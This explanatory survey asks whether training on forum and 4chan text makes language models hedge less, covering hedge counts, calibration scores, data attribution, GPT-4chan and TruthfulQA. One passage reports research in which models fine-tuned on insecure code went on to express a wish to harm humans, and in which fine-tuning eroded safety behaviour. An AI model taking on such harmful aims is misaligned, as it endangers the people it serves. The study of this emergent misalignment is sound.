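# How training on unfiltered web and social-media text affects a language model's tone and hedging

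## How a model gets its tone, and how hedging is measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns to do this from an enormous body of existing text, much of it from the web, which developers usually clean first. Some developers and commentators think this cleaning changes a model's tone as well as its knowledge. They think a model trained on raw forum threads and social-media posts is more assertive than one trained on filtered text, meaning that it commits more strongly to its claims and hedges less. A hedge is an expression such as "I think" or "maybe" that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim.

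People seldom make the claim in exactly that form, but a similar one appears in the model card (the description a developer publishes alongside a model) for *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (2026), a hobbyist's reworking of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The developer says the model's benchmark scores support earlier speculation about the value of data from 4chan, an anonymous message board, and advertises that the model banters and will "roast" the user. The card does not mention hedging. Rudeness and certainty may well occur together in forum text, but they are different properties, so an experiment on one does not settle questions about the other.

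### Where text enters training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives the opening of a document, which might be a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation, and adjusts its parameters so that the real continuation becomes more probable. In symbols, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token (word or word fragment) at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Nothing in this formula refers to truth, courtesy or doubt. "Maybe" becomes probable wherever writers tended to write "maybe".

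Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and has no fixed manner. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, compares a base model to an author who must model every character in a story. A base model can already play a rudimentary assistant if a user gives it the transcript of a helpful conversation to continue. In post-training, developers make that role the default by fine-tuning the model on example answers and then rewarding the answers they prefer. Post-training also changes how much a model hedges, so the public sees any effect of forum text from pretraining only after that change.

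Developers can also add new text after a model's initial training. In continued pretraining, they run the same next-token objective on a fresh body of text. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, did this to Llama-3-8B with legal, biomedical, literary and other text. They used 68.6 million tokens from each domain so that the amount of text could not explain differences between the resulting models. The models scored differently on a personality questionnaire, but its multiple-choice answers are only distantly related to hedging. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, often pairs of a prompt and a reply, and developers commonly train only on the reply. A rude forum post is therefore one more document in continued pretraining, but in fine-tuning it can become the reply the model learns to give a user.

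"Filtered" is also a loose word, and comparing "filtered" with "unfiltered" models means little without knowing what the filter removed. Filters that remove toxic, low-quality or informal writing are relevant to tone, but others are not. For example, Wang and colleagues removed copyrighted collections, and Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, removed every Latin letter and Arabic numeral from a library of Classical Chinese. Filtering can also be partial. Researchers whose work The Decoder covered suggest including controlled amounts of toxic text instead of excluding it all.

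### Copying, speaker inference and erosion

At least three processes could make a model sound blunter after training on forum text. When the change should appear depends on which process caused it.

The simplest explanation for a model's tone is that the model copies its training text. It uses hedges and boosters (expressions such as "definitely" that raise a speaker's commitment) about as often as they appeared in similar settings in that text. Predicting the effect of forum text therefore requires counting how often these expressions appear in it. If forum posters write "I think" constantly, training on more forum text should produce more hedging. Copying also implies that a model's expressions of doubt will follow the habits of a genre, whether or not the model has the relevant knowledge.

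Chen and colleagues tested that last implication on a small model that they trained from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese and never post-trained. They asked it questions inside and outside the scope of its corpus and counted phrases of doubt in the output. The rate was 8.3% for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the phrases signaled ignorance. The pattern comes from court etiquette in the old texts, where officials announce "This foolish minister does not know" and then answer at length. The model did carry some information about what was real, since invented historical events had 2.39 times the perplexity of real ones, meaning that the model predicted their wording much less well.

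The same team ran four English GPT-2 models, trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and found doubt markers at roughly 4% for both kinds of question. Three Japanese models almost never produced any. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the Japanese models' training on Wikipedia, whose encyclopedic register rarely hedges, and conclude that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses doubt. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The groups of models also differ in language and in the list of markers counted, the Japanese test used only ten questions, and the 8.3% against 3.5% comparison rests on seven snapshots of a single training run, which the team itself calls suggestive. The finding that none of the eight models expressed significantly more doubt on unfamiliar questions is better supported. If encyclopedic prose does rarely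 hedge, a filter that favours it would remove hedges from the training text, and a model that copies that text would hedge less after filtering, which is the reverse of the popular claim.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) provides a second line of evidence on copying. Xia and colleagues asked open models for an answer and then for the probability that it was right. For each case, they retrieved some training examples that resembled the question and answer and others that resembled talk about confidence, then used training gradients to estimate which set had more influence on the stated probability. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model, the examples about the topic had more influence in 0.78 comparisons for every one in which the confidence examples did. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the ratio was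 1.42. So the larger model seems to have relied more on the wording of confidence than on the topic, unlike the smaller one. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such influence estimates are noisy, and they measured probabilities the models were asked to give rather than hedges the models used unprompted.

Speaker inference works at the level of character. Marks and colleagues propose that training on a reply provides evidence about what sort of person would answer that prompt in that way. The assistant then becomes more like that sort of person, including in ways the training text never showed. In the experiments they use as their leading example, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests later expressed a wish to harm humans. This wider change disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, because complying with such a request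 is not evidence of malice.

If the same idea applies to forum text, a model that learns forum replies as its own answers should become more forum-like in general, and its hedging should change even on subjects the forum never covered. If the training examples instead include an instruction to imitate a forum poster, most of that spread should disappear. Whether the model hedges more or less depends on the kind of poster it learns from, since loudmouths and nervous beginners asking for help are both typical on forums.

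There is some support for the general process. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could pass to the assistant. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) includes the expression of uncertainty among the tendencies that make up a persona, so hedging could change too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, are more skeptical. They suggest that "persona" may be a high-level, correlational description, and that a shift toward a toxic personality could equally be a rise in the probability of bad tokens already present from pretraining. That explanation makes speaker inference harder to distinguish from copying.

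An assistant learns its careful manner in post-training, and further training on any other text may wear that manner away, a process researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety behaviour that a model learned earlier. The closest study to hedging is *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025), in which Shi, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 assistant on HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions. The model became much worse at declining questions it could not answer. Simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and only 60 updates on suitable examples restored much of the lost behaviour. Shi and colleagues infer that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to say it doesn't know but left the underlying signal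 intact.

That result is consistent with both erosion and copying. HotpotQA supplies an answer to every question, so a model that imitated it would also stop saying "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of content from the effect of training itself somewhat better. They fine-tuned assistants on chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets made the models behave worse on unrelated prompts, and the downvoted answers did more harm. The drift therefore depended partly on what the answers were like, but some of it occurred even with good answers. Zhang and colleagues used model judges to score harmlessness and alignment, and did not count hedges.

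Further training does not always erode a model's alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that the alignment of post-trained models did not return to its level at the end of pretraining, even after substantial further training on harmless material. The effects of the pretraining text also lasted through post-training. If tone behaves the same way, the choice of pretraining text could affect the finished assistant's tone.

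All three processes may operate at once. A researcher can separate their effects by training a second copy of the same assistant on an equal amount of neutral text. If erosion alone is responsible, this copy should drift about as far as the forum-trained copy. Any extra change in the forum-trained copy points to copying or speaker inference, which can be distinguished by testing whether the change spreads to topics and phrases missing from the forum. A base model is also useful to test because it has no assistant manner to lose.

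### What counts as a hedge

"I think Australia's capital is Canberra" contains a hedge, "It's definitely Canberra" contains a booster, and "It's Canberra" is a plain statement with neither. Linguists also make finer distinctions, and *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) brought several of them into the study of language models. Some hedges make the content less precise ("about 5,000 metres"), while others reduce the speaker's commitment to it ("I believe"). Factive verbs such as "realize" strengthen a claim by taking its truth for granted without asserting it. Phrases that refer to a source can strengthen a claim ("according to *Nature*") or weaken it ("I heard").

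Losing hedges and gaining boosters are separate changes. Deleting "I think" from a sentence makes it sound surer without adding any word of certainty. The two kinds of marker can even rise together, which a single scale from "hedged" to "assertive" would hide. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) told seven models about a user's recent mood (lonely, happy, angry or one of four others) and compared the replies with those given when the models weren't told the mood. Hedges became significantly more frequent in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and mood, and boosters in 42.

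A larger problem is that people use "hedging" for several habits, and only some of them concern doubt about facts. "I think you meant to write…" is usually a courtesy from someone who is sure about the typo. The Chinese minister's professed ignorance is more purely a courtesy. A disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" marks the limits of a role and may precede a confident answer. A refusal withholds the answer. Models can also avoid a judgment without using any uncertain words. When Li and colleagues presented stories of personal conflict as the user's own, models withheld 27.7% to 46.3% of the criticisms they had made when the same stories were about a third party. When posts stated an opinion, models sometimes avoided judging it with a stock remark such as "it's a complex issue".

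Someone who complains that chatbots hedge may mean any of these. Forum training could plausibly reduce disclaimers and diplomacy while leaving factual doubt unchanged, and most users would then find the model far more assertive. Evaluations have not helped much to distinguish these kinds of hedging. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) points out that they have generally examined hedging, stated confidence and the withholding of answers separately.

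### Counting hedges

The easiest method is to count words from a list. Li and colleagues calculated the average number of listed hedges per sentence, and did the same for boosters. Because "think", "feel" and "believe" are ambiguous, they counted these verbs only when the writer used them in the first person to introduce a claim, so "I think this is wrong" counts and "think about it" does not. The rule helps, but it still counts "I think this should work for you", which on a help forum is often a polite way to offer a solution. Zhou and colleagues read a sample of such answers and found "I think" used in this polite way 25 times.

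Booster counts are misleading in the same way. Zhou and colleagues also read 100 uses of "100%" from question and answer posts. Forty-four came with a negation, and half of those expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Three meant complete certainty. A list that classes "100%" as a booster would get the typical case wrong, most often in informal text, which is the material at issue. Sentence length also distorts the results. A model that picks up a forum's clipped style will show fewer hedges per sentence because its sentences are shorter, so a careful count also includes a rate per word or per claim.

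Classifiers and prompted models can find hedges that word lists miss. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) prompted a language model to extract hedges from single sentences, with worked examples that included "August 2011 sounds familiar" and "1964 is what comes to mind". Few word lists would contain either phrase. But the result depends on the examples and on how the judging model interprets text, and a single sentence gives that model little context for telling doubt from tact.

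Human coders can read the whole exchange and remain the check on every other method, but they are slow and disagree with one another. Li and colleagues had three experts label the stance of 140 responses. For the stories of conflict, the experts judged whether the response implied that the user had acted wrongly; for the opinion posts, they judged whether it agreed, partly agreed, disagreed or took no side. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts reached 0.72 on one set of posts and 0.82 on the other, though one pair reached only 0.57. A model judge's agreement with the experts' majority verdict was 0.78 and 0.76. These figures are for stance, which is broader than hedging and probably easier to see, so they don't guarantee that the same judge could tell factual doubt from politeness.

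### Scoring confidence against accuracy

Counting hedges shows how often a model hedges, but not whether it hedges in the right places. That depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence, actual or expressed, matches how often it is right. A model can sound assertive without being honest, and calibration scores are one way to detect this.

To compute such a score, a researcher first has to turn words into numbers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, had models choose among seven labels from "very low" to "very high" and spaced the labels evenly from 0 to 1. They then used two standard measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

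$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared error of each answer:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

In this formula $f_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both measures.

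Suppose a model gives 20 answers. It marks ten with "I'm sure", which the researcher reads as 0.9, and nine of those are right. It marks the other ten with "maybe", read as 0.5, and four of those are right. The "I'm sure" group has no gap at all. The "maybe" group has a gap of 0.1 and makes up half the answers, so

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.9 - 0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.4 - 0.5| = 0.05.$$

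For the Brier score, each right "I'm sure" answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and the one wrong "I'm sure" answer adds $0.9^2 = 0.81$, for a total of 0.90. Each "maybe" adds 0.25 whether right or wrong, for a total of 2.50. The score is $3.40/20 = 0.17$.

If the same model gave the same 20 answers but said "I'm sure" every time, its stated confidence would be 0.9, while only 13 of the 20 answers, or 65%, would be right. ECE would rise to 0.25 and the Brier score to 0.29, although the model's knowledge would not have changed. ECE does not measure whether confidence helps users tell good answers from doubtful ones. A model that attached a confidence of 0.65 to every answer would have a perfect ECE of 0, but its users could not tell which answers to doubt. The Brier score does reflect that loss, at about 0.23.

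All these figures depend on reading "maybe" as 0.5. If the researcher had chosen 0.4, the original ECE would have been zero. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) collected up to 180 confidence ratings per phrase and fitted a distribution to them, so that each phrase stands for a range of values. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) converts in the other direction, from a number to a suitable hedge, using a meta-analysis as a guide. Plain statements are harder to convert because they contain no marker. A researcher can treat "It's Canberra" as complete certainty or leave it out of the calculation. If a model has swapped its hedges for plain statements, that choice could determine whether it looks badly overconfident or barely changed.

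## What web text teaches a model about certainty

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues made an early count of the kind needed to test the copying explanation. They counted phrases of doubt and certainty in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile, a popular open collection of pretraining text. Each Stack Exchange post is either a question or an answer, so researchers can compare people who want information with people who are trying to supply it.

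### Askers and answerers

The search covered five hedging phrases and seven boosting ones. Hedges occurred 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. Boosters were more common in questions, at 280 per million words compared with 104 in answers. The breakdown by phrase affects how much can be concluded from these totals.

| Phrase | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
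|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| "it should be" | 34.3 | 68.2 |
| "it could be" | 12.3 | 28.3 |
| "it might be" | 10.3 | 33.6 |
| "maybe it's" | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| **All five hedges** | **222.3** | **436.2** |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| "I'm sure" or "I am sure" | 25.1 | 19.5 |
| "it must be" | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| "I'm certain" or "I am certain" | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **All seven boosters** | **279.6** | **103.7** |

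Zhou and colleagues found more boosters in questions than in answers, but their counts are poor evidence that askers sound more certain than answerers. They illustrate the result with "I'm sure" and "It must be", but "I know" accounts for nearly all of it. Without that phrase, boosters are equally common in questions and answers, at about 34 per million words, and "It must be" is more common in answers. "I know" is also a doubtful booster, because someone who writes "I know how to sort a list, but…" is telling readers what they can skip. A simple phrase search would also catch the hedge "as far as I know".

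The result for hedges is more robust. "I think" makes up most of the total, but the other four phrases together are also about twice as common in answers as in questions. One of the four, "it should be", can be an instruction rather than a hedge ("it should be a string, not a number"). Without it, the remaining three appear 26 times per million words in questions and 65 times in answers. The gap is smaller if we count by post, at 51 hedges per thousand questions and 64 per thousand answers, because questions are longer (roughly 230 words, compared with 146 for answers).

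At 64 hedges per thousand answers, more than nine answers in ten contain none of the five phrases. Some of these hedge in other ways, with "probably" or "seems", and many presumably just state the solution. The counts don't show how much of Stack Exchange consists of plain statements, because they don't separate these two groups.

People who answer questions hedge more than those who ask them, partly out of politeness. As the previous section described, answerers often write "I think" to soften an instruction or a correction. Askers use words of certainty to be modest. Zhou and colleagues read a sample of posts containing "I'm sure" and found that askers used it 34 times to admit ignorance or to present themselves as part of the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", where the writer is sure only that somebody else will find the problem easy. Another 22 uses narrowed a problem down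 by ruling something out. Askers were also more likely to use "100%" when expressing doubt, with 14 such uses in a sample of 50 from questions, compared with 8 in a sample of 50 from answers.

Web text varies in how much it hedges, and a model can learn to express doubt from it even if developers don't clean the data. On Stack Exchange, the rate of hedging per word differs by a factor of two between questions and answers. A model that copied the answers would pick up many uses of "I think", many of which writers include to be polite. But Stack Exchange is a moderated technical help site, and its users' habits may not extend to boards where nobody expects help.

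### Certainty phrases in prompts

Zhou and colleagues counted these phrases to explain an odd experimental result. They had given GPT-3, an OpenAI model, trivia questions followed by the start of an answer for it to complete, such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's…". They tried fifty such openings on four sets of questions. Three sets had 200 questions each, drawn from the TriviaQA collection, Google searches and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the fourth had 53 questions about capital cities.

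GPT-3 answered questions less accurately after boosters, such as "I'm certain it's", than after hedges, such as "I would need to double check but maybe it's". Its accuracy averaged 40% after boosters and 47% after hedges. On TriviaQA, it was 42% after the first of those phrases and 56% after the second. We might expect the opposite from a model that had absorbed the meaning of these phrases, since people who say they are certain are presumably right more often than people who say "maybe". Hedges also led to higher accuracy than boosters on TriviaQA in four of the five other models tested, including GPT-4 (82% against 79%). The exception was the smallest model, which got fewer than one question in ten right either way.

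The gap between 47% and 40% may not reflect certainty alone. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to what they class as factive verbs, which take the truth of a claim for granted and appear in 11 of the 18 boosting openings. "We realize it's" did worst, with 14% on the capitals, where many other openings gave a perfect score. Some boosters without a factive verb did well, and "Undoubtedly it's" and "With 100% confidence it's" were both among the ten best prompts on the *Jeopardy!* questions.

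Some hedges, such as "Wikipedia says it's" and "Online says it's", lower the speaker's own commitment but also point to a source, and these were among the most successful openings. "Online says it's" scored 66% on TriviaQA and was the only opening there to beat the bare question, which scored 63%. On *Jeopardy!*, no opening beat the bare question. Expressing doubt therefore does not reliably get better answers from a model, though it often works better than expressing certainty.

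The Stack Exchange counts offer a possible explanation. Training mostly on questions that contain "I know" gives a model little basis for producing a correct answer after "We know it's". This fits the factive verbs, since "know" is one and "I know" appears much more often in questions than in answers. It also fits "it must be", which is more common in answers and was the best of all the openings on *Jeopardy!*, at 39%. It explains much less about "I'm certain", which is rare in both questions and answers.

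This explanation remains a conjecture, because the Pile is a stand-in for GPT-3's own training text and Zhou and colleagues did not train a model without the question posts to see whether the effect would disappear. They did rule out the rival explanation that unusual phrases confuse the model, since how predictable an opening was had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.03).

A hedge in the prompt made GPT-3's predictions more tentative, even though its answers were more often right. When it answered correctly, it gave the right answer slightly less probability after a hedge than after a booster on three of the four question sets (53% against 55% on TriviaQA, for example). It also spread the remaining probability more evenly over the alternatives.

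Numbers in the prompt had a similar effect. After "I'm 90% sure it's", GPT-3 was right on 57% of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy usually peaked when the stated figure was between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. For 21 of the 28 combinations of wording and question set, GPT-3 gave the right answer a lower probability at 100% than at 90%. We would expect this from a model trained on text in which "100%" tends to follow "not".

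The researchers chose the phrase in these tests, but in a smaller one they let GPT-3 decide when to use it. They showed the model about fifty worked examples in which a hedge followed only the answers it had assigned a low probability, then gave it 100 new questions. It was right 74% of the time when it added a hedge and 83% when it didn't, so the hedges were somewhat informative. When the examples taught it to add a booster to probable answers instead, its accuracy was 80% with the booster and 79% without, so the boosters would not have helped users judge which answers to trust.

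### Hedging on other platforms

The popular claim is usually about rougher sites than Stack Exchange. Knight, Adolphs and Carter (*Formality in digital discourse*, 2013) counted 30 common hedging expressions in a million words of British online writing from 2010 and 2011. Discussion boards had one for every 86 words, tweets one for every 101 and blogs one for every 105. Text messages had the most, one for every 72 words, although people mostly send them to friends and have less need to be tactful.

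These rates certainly overstate doubt. The three most common items on the list were "just", "really" and "only", and "just" expresses no doubt in a phrase like "just do it". Comparisons of single expressions with the British National Corpus, a large sample of general English, are more informative. The online writers used "maybe" and "guess" more than people do in either speech or general writing. "I think" was more common online than in general writing and about as common as in speech, while "generally" and "relatively" were less common than in general writing. Filtering out informal text might therefore change which hedges a model learns more than how many, with "generally" replacing "maybe". To users, the model may well then sound less like an unsure person and more like a careful textbook.

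*Epistemic stance in the climate change debate* compares Reddit and Twitter (now X) using 1.2 million words about climate change. Reddit users used more markers of epistemic stance than Twitter users. These markers include hedges and comments on whether a claim is factual or a source is reliable. Climate sceptics hedged the likelihood of their claims less than people who accepted climate change, and wrote more about the reliability of their opponents. Two samples from the same site could therefore teach a model different habits, depending on which communities they came from.

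The evidence on 4chan is about anger. *A Comparison of Online Hate on Reddit and 4chan* (2022) sorted the words in posts about the 2020 US election into psychological categories and found considerably more anger and negative emotion on 4chan than on Reddit. This supports the board's reputation for rudeness but doesn't show how often its users hedge. Counting hedges in a public archive of posts would take much less work than training a model on them, and it would test the copying explanation in the case where people most often invoke it.

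Edited text, which filters tend to favour, is no more uniform. *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012) reports that annotators marked 23% of sentences as uncertain in a Wikipedia collection and 17% in a collection of biomedical articles. In small samples of writing about genetically modified organisms, popular texts had a higher share of uncertain sentences (28%) than scientific ones (20%), though the difference was not statistically significant. The Wikipedia figure includes "weasel words", vague attributions such as "some people say", which its editors discourage. Even so, it fits poorly with the suggestion by Chen and colleagues, in the previous section, that encyclopedic prose rarely hedges. Their evidence came from Japanese models, and Japanese and English Wikipedia may differ in how much they hedge.

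*A Corpus-Based Analysis of Hedges and Boosters in English Academic Articles* (Takimoto, 2015) found more hedges than boosters in academic writing across eight disciplines. Philosophers used a lot of both, and natural scientists used relatively little of either. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reviews research that found a decline in hedging in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021, which the researchers connected with a more promotional style. It adds that hedging varies between the sections of an article, so the choice between training on abstracts and full papers could affect what a model learns.

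| Text | Rate of hedging | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange questions | 222 per million words | Five phrases (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Stack Exchange answers | 436 per million words | The same five phrases |
| Discussion boards | About 11,600 per million words | 30 expressions, including "just" (Knight and colleagues) |
| Tweets | About 9,900 per million words | The same 30 expressions |
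| Blogs | About 9,500 per million words | The same 30 expressions |
| Wikipedia | 23% of sentences | Sentences annotated as uncertain (*Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*) |
| Biomedical articles | 17% of sentences | Sentences annotated as uncertain |

The hedging rates in the table can be compared within a study but not between studies. The rate for discussion boards is about 27 times the rate for Stack Exchange answers, but nearly all of that difference must come from the longer and looser list of expressions counted in the discussion boards. For the same reason, the figures cannot be used to rank the platforms against Wikipedia or biomedical writing. They do show that informal web text contains a great many hedging expressions, and that discussion boards had more of them than tweets or blogs did.

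### Tracing a stated confidence back to training text

A count shows what text a model could have copied, but Xia and colleagues tried to find out what a model draws on when it states its confidence. Their method, TracVC, produced the headline figures in the previous section, and how far those figures can be trusted depends on how it works.

After a model answers a question and states a probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that its answer is right, researchers search its training data twice. The first search looks for the ten texts that share the most distinctive words with the question and answer. The second looks for the ten that best match the request for a probability and the number the model gave. For a question about an escape from Alcatraz, the first search should return texts about Alcatraz, and the second should return texts on any subject that mention probability and confidence.

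The next step estimates how much each of the 20 texts influenced the model. A gradient is the direction in which training on a piece of text would push the model's parameters. If the gradient for an old training text points the same way as the gradient for the new exchange, training on the old text probably made the new exchange more likely. Xia and colleagues measure the agreement with cosine similarity:

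$$\psi(d) = \frac{g_d \cdot g_x}{\lVert g_d \rVert \, \lVert g_x \rVert}$$

Here $g_d$ is the gradient for training text $d$, and $g_x$ is the gradient for the whole exchange, from the question to the stated probability. The score is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. To save computation, the team took gradients only with respect to the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the network.

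Finally, they compare every text about the topic with every text about confidence, which makes 100 comparisons per question for ten texts of each kind. The content-over-confidence ratio is

$$\text{ccr} = \frac{\text{comparisons in which the topic text has the higher score}}{\text{comparisons in which the confidence text has the higher score}}$$

Xia and colleagues pooled comparisons from 4,817 questions in five collections. The ratio is the number of comparisons the topic texts won divided by the number they lost. Topic texts won about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B (a ratio of 0.78) and about 59% for OLMo2-7B (1.42), so neither model is close to relying on one kind of text alone.

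The difference also shrinks on pretraining text alone, where the ratios were 0.75 and 1.12, or about 43% and 53% of comparisons. Much of the smaller model's high score came from its post-training data, where the ratio was 1.72. OLMo-7B, an older model of about the same size, had a ratio of 1.11 on pretraining text. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns of style, but this is a guess, because the study included only one model above 8 billion parameters.

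The result for the larger model also depends on the choice of summary. In more than half of cases, the most influential text for OLMo2-13B was a pretraining text about confidence, which agrees with the ratio. But topic texts had a higher average influence score, which contradicts it. Xia and colleagues report the conflict and prefer the ratio because extreme scores can't dominate it. That is reasonable, but a strong effect would have shown up on all three measures.

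The researchers' robustness check raises a further doubt. When they repeated the calculation without the model's stated probability, the ratio fell only from 0.78 to 0.75 for the larger model and from 1.42 to 1.41 for the smaller. They conclude that the method is robust, but the result also means that the score can't depend much on the stated probability. It may mostly reflect which training texts resemble the question, the answer and the researchers' request for a probability. In that case, the ratio describes how the model processes the whole exchange and is weaker evidence of where its confidence came from.

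The search by shared words can miss a text that discusses the same fact in different language, and it can return one that merely repeats a word such as "confidence". *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026), which studies how to trace answers to source documents, makes the related argument that a sound test has to separate real support from a resemblance in topic or vocabulary. TracVC misses any training text that neither search retrieves, however much that text shaped the model.

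Estimating influence from gradients is also a substitute for the direct test, which is to remove the texts, retrain the model and see what changes. Xia and colleagues note that such estimates sometimes predict the effects of retraining poorly. They had good reason not to retrain, since it can take far more computing. Their experiments took about 642 GPU hours, whereas the retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700.

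A different estimator might give a different answer. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of attributing a model's behaviour to its training data and found that no method was best at every task, and that the results were sensitive to how each test was designed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that relying on one family of methods can give an incomplete view.

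Xia and colleagues traced probabilities that a model gave on request, not hedges it offered spontaneously, and this is the most serious limit on applying their results to forum text. The second search looks for the words used in the request, so it would seldom return an ordinary forum post full of "maybe" and "I guess". To test whether forum hedges shape a model's own, a researcher could retrieve posts that contain those phrases and compute the gradient only for hedges the model produces without being asked for a probability.

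## Two models fine-tuned on 4chan posts

Training a model on forum text is the most direct way to learn what that text does to it. Two developers have done this with 4chan posts and reported surprising benefits. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, said his GPT-4chan was more truthful than other models of its kind. In 2026 the developer of the Assistant_Pepe models said 4chan data had made them more capable. Neither developer measured hedging, and people can easily mistake a frank, confident tone for truthfulness or capability.

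### GPT-4chan

Kilcher started with GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters. As he explains in his model card, *GPT-4chan*, he fine-tuned it for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on 3.5 years of posts from /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. The posts date from 2016 to 2019. GPT-J did not write like an assistant before the fine-tuning, and Kilcher did not try to make it do so. His model continues 4chan threads, so it answers a question with the kind of reply that a thread might contain.

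The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, covered the controversy. On June 3, 2022, Kilcher released a video about the model in which he described running bots on /pol/. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, and the number of posts eventually exposed them as bots. He also put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the site restricted access to it and then disabled it. On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it.

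Kilcher said the model picked up the board's tone very well, including its trolling and its "deep distrust of any information whatsoever". But he also called it "more truthful, yes more truthful, than any other GPT out there", as AI Business reported in *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. His evidence was the TruthfulQA benchmark. According to his model card, GPT-4chan significantly outperformed both GPT-J and OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on it. In the same card, he warns readers not to treat the model's output as "truthful".

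### What TruthfulQA measures

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. When they asked GPT-3 whether coughing can stop a heart attack, its answer was that coughing can help. When they asked who really caused 9/11, its answer was the US government.

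Lin and colleagues call such errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that the training text makes probable. Mistakes in multiplication are different, because a model makes them when it hasn't learned its training text well enough. Learning the text better should fix those mistakes, but it could also make the model more likely to repeat a popular superstition.

To find difficult questions, the team tested drafts on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them first. GPT-3's low score therefore comes partly from how they chose the questions, and another model can beat it without being more truthful in general.

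The benchmark has two forms. In the generation form, the model writes an answer and a judge decides whether it is truthful. An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false claims, so "I don't know" and "No comment" both pass, and a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect score. Lin and colleagues wanted to catch false claims, and they point out that it would be hard to tell whether a model "knows" an answer it hasn't given.

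For that reason, they also score whether an answer is informative. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. Its answers were true 58% of the time, but both true and informative only 21% of the time, so most of its true answers were uninformative. The person who took the test for comparison gave true answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time.

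In the multiple-choice form, the model writes nothing. Researchers calculate how probable it finds each of several prewritten answers, some true and some false. The original score, now known as MC2, is the true answers' share of the total probability:

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} P(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T} P(a \mid q) + \sum_{a \in F} P(a \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $T$ is the set of true answers and $F$ is the set of false ones. A simpler score, MC1, uses one correct answer alongside false ones and measures whether the model gives the correct answer the highest probability. Suppose a model gives two true answers probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and one false answer a probability of 0.03. Its MC2 score is 0.5. Its MC1 score is 0 even if the correct option is the answer with probability 0.02, because the false answer has a higher probability.

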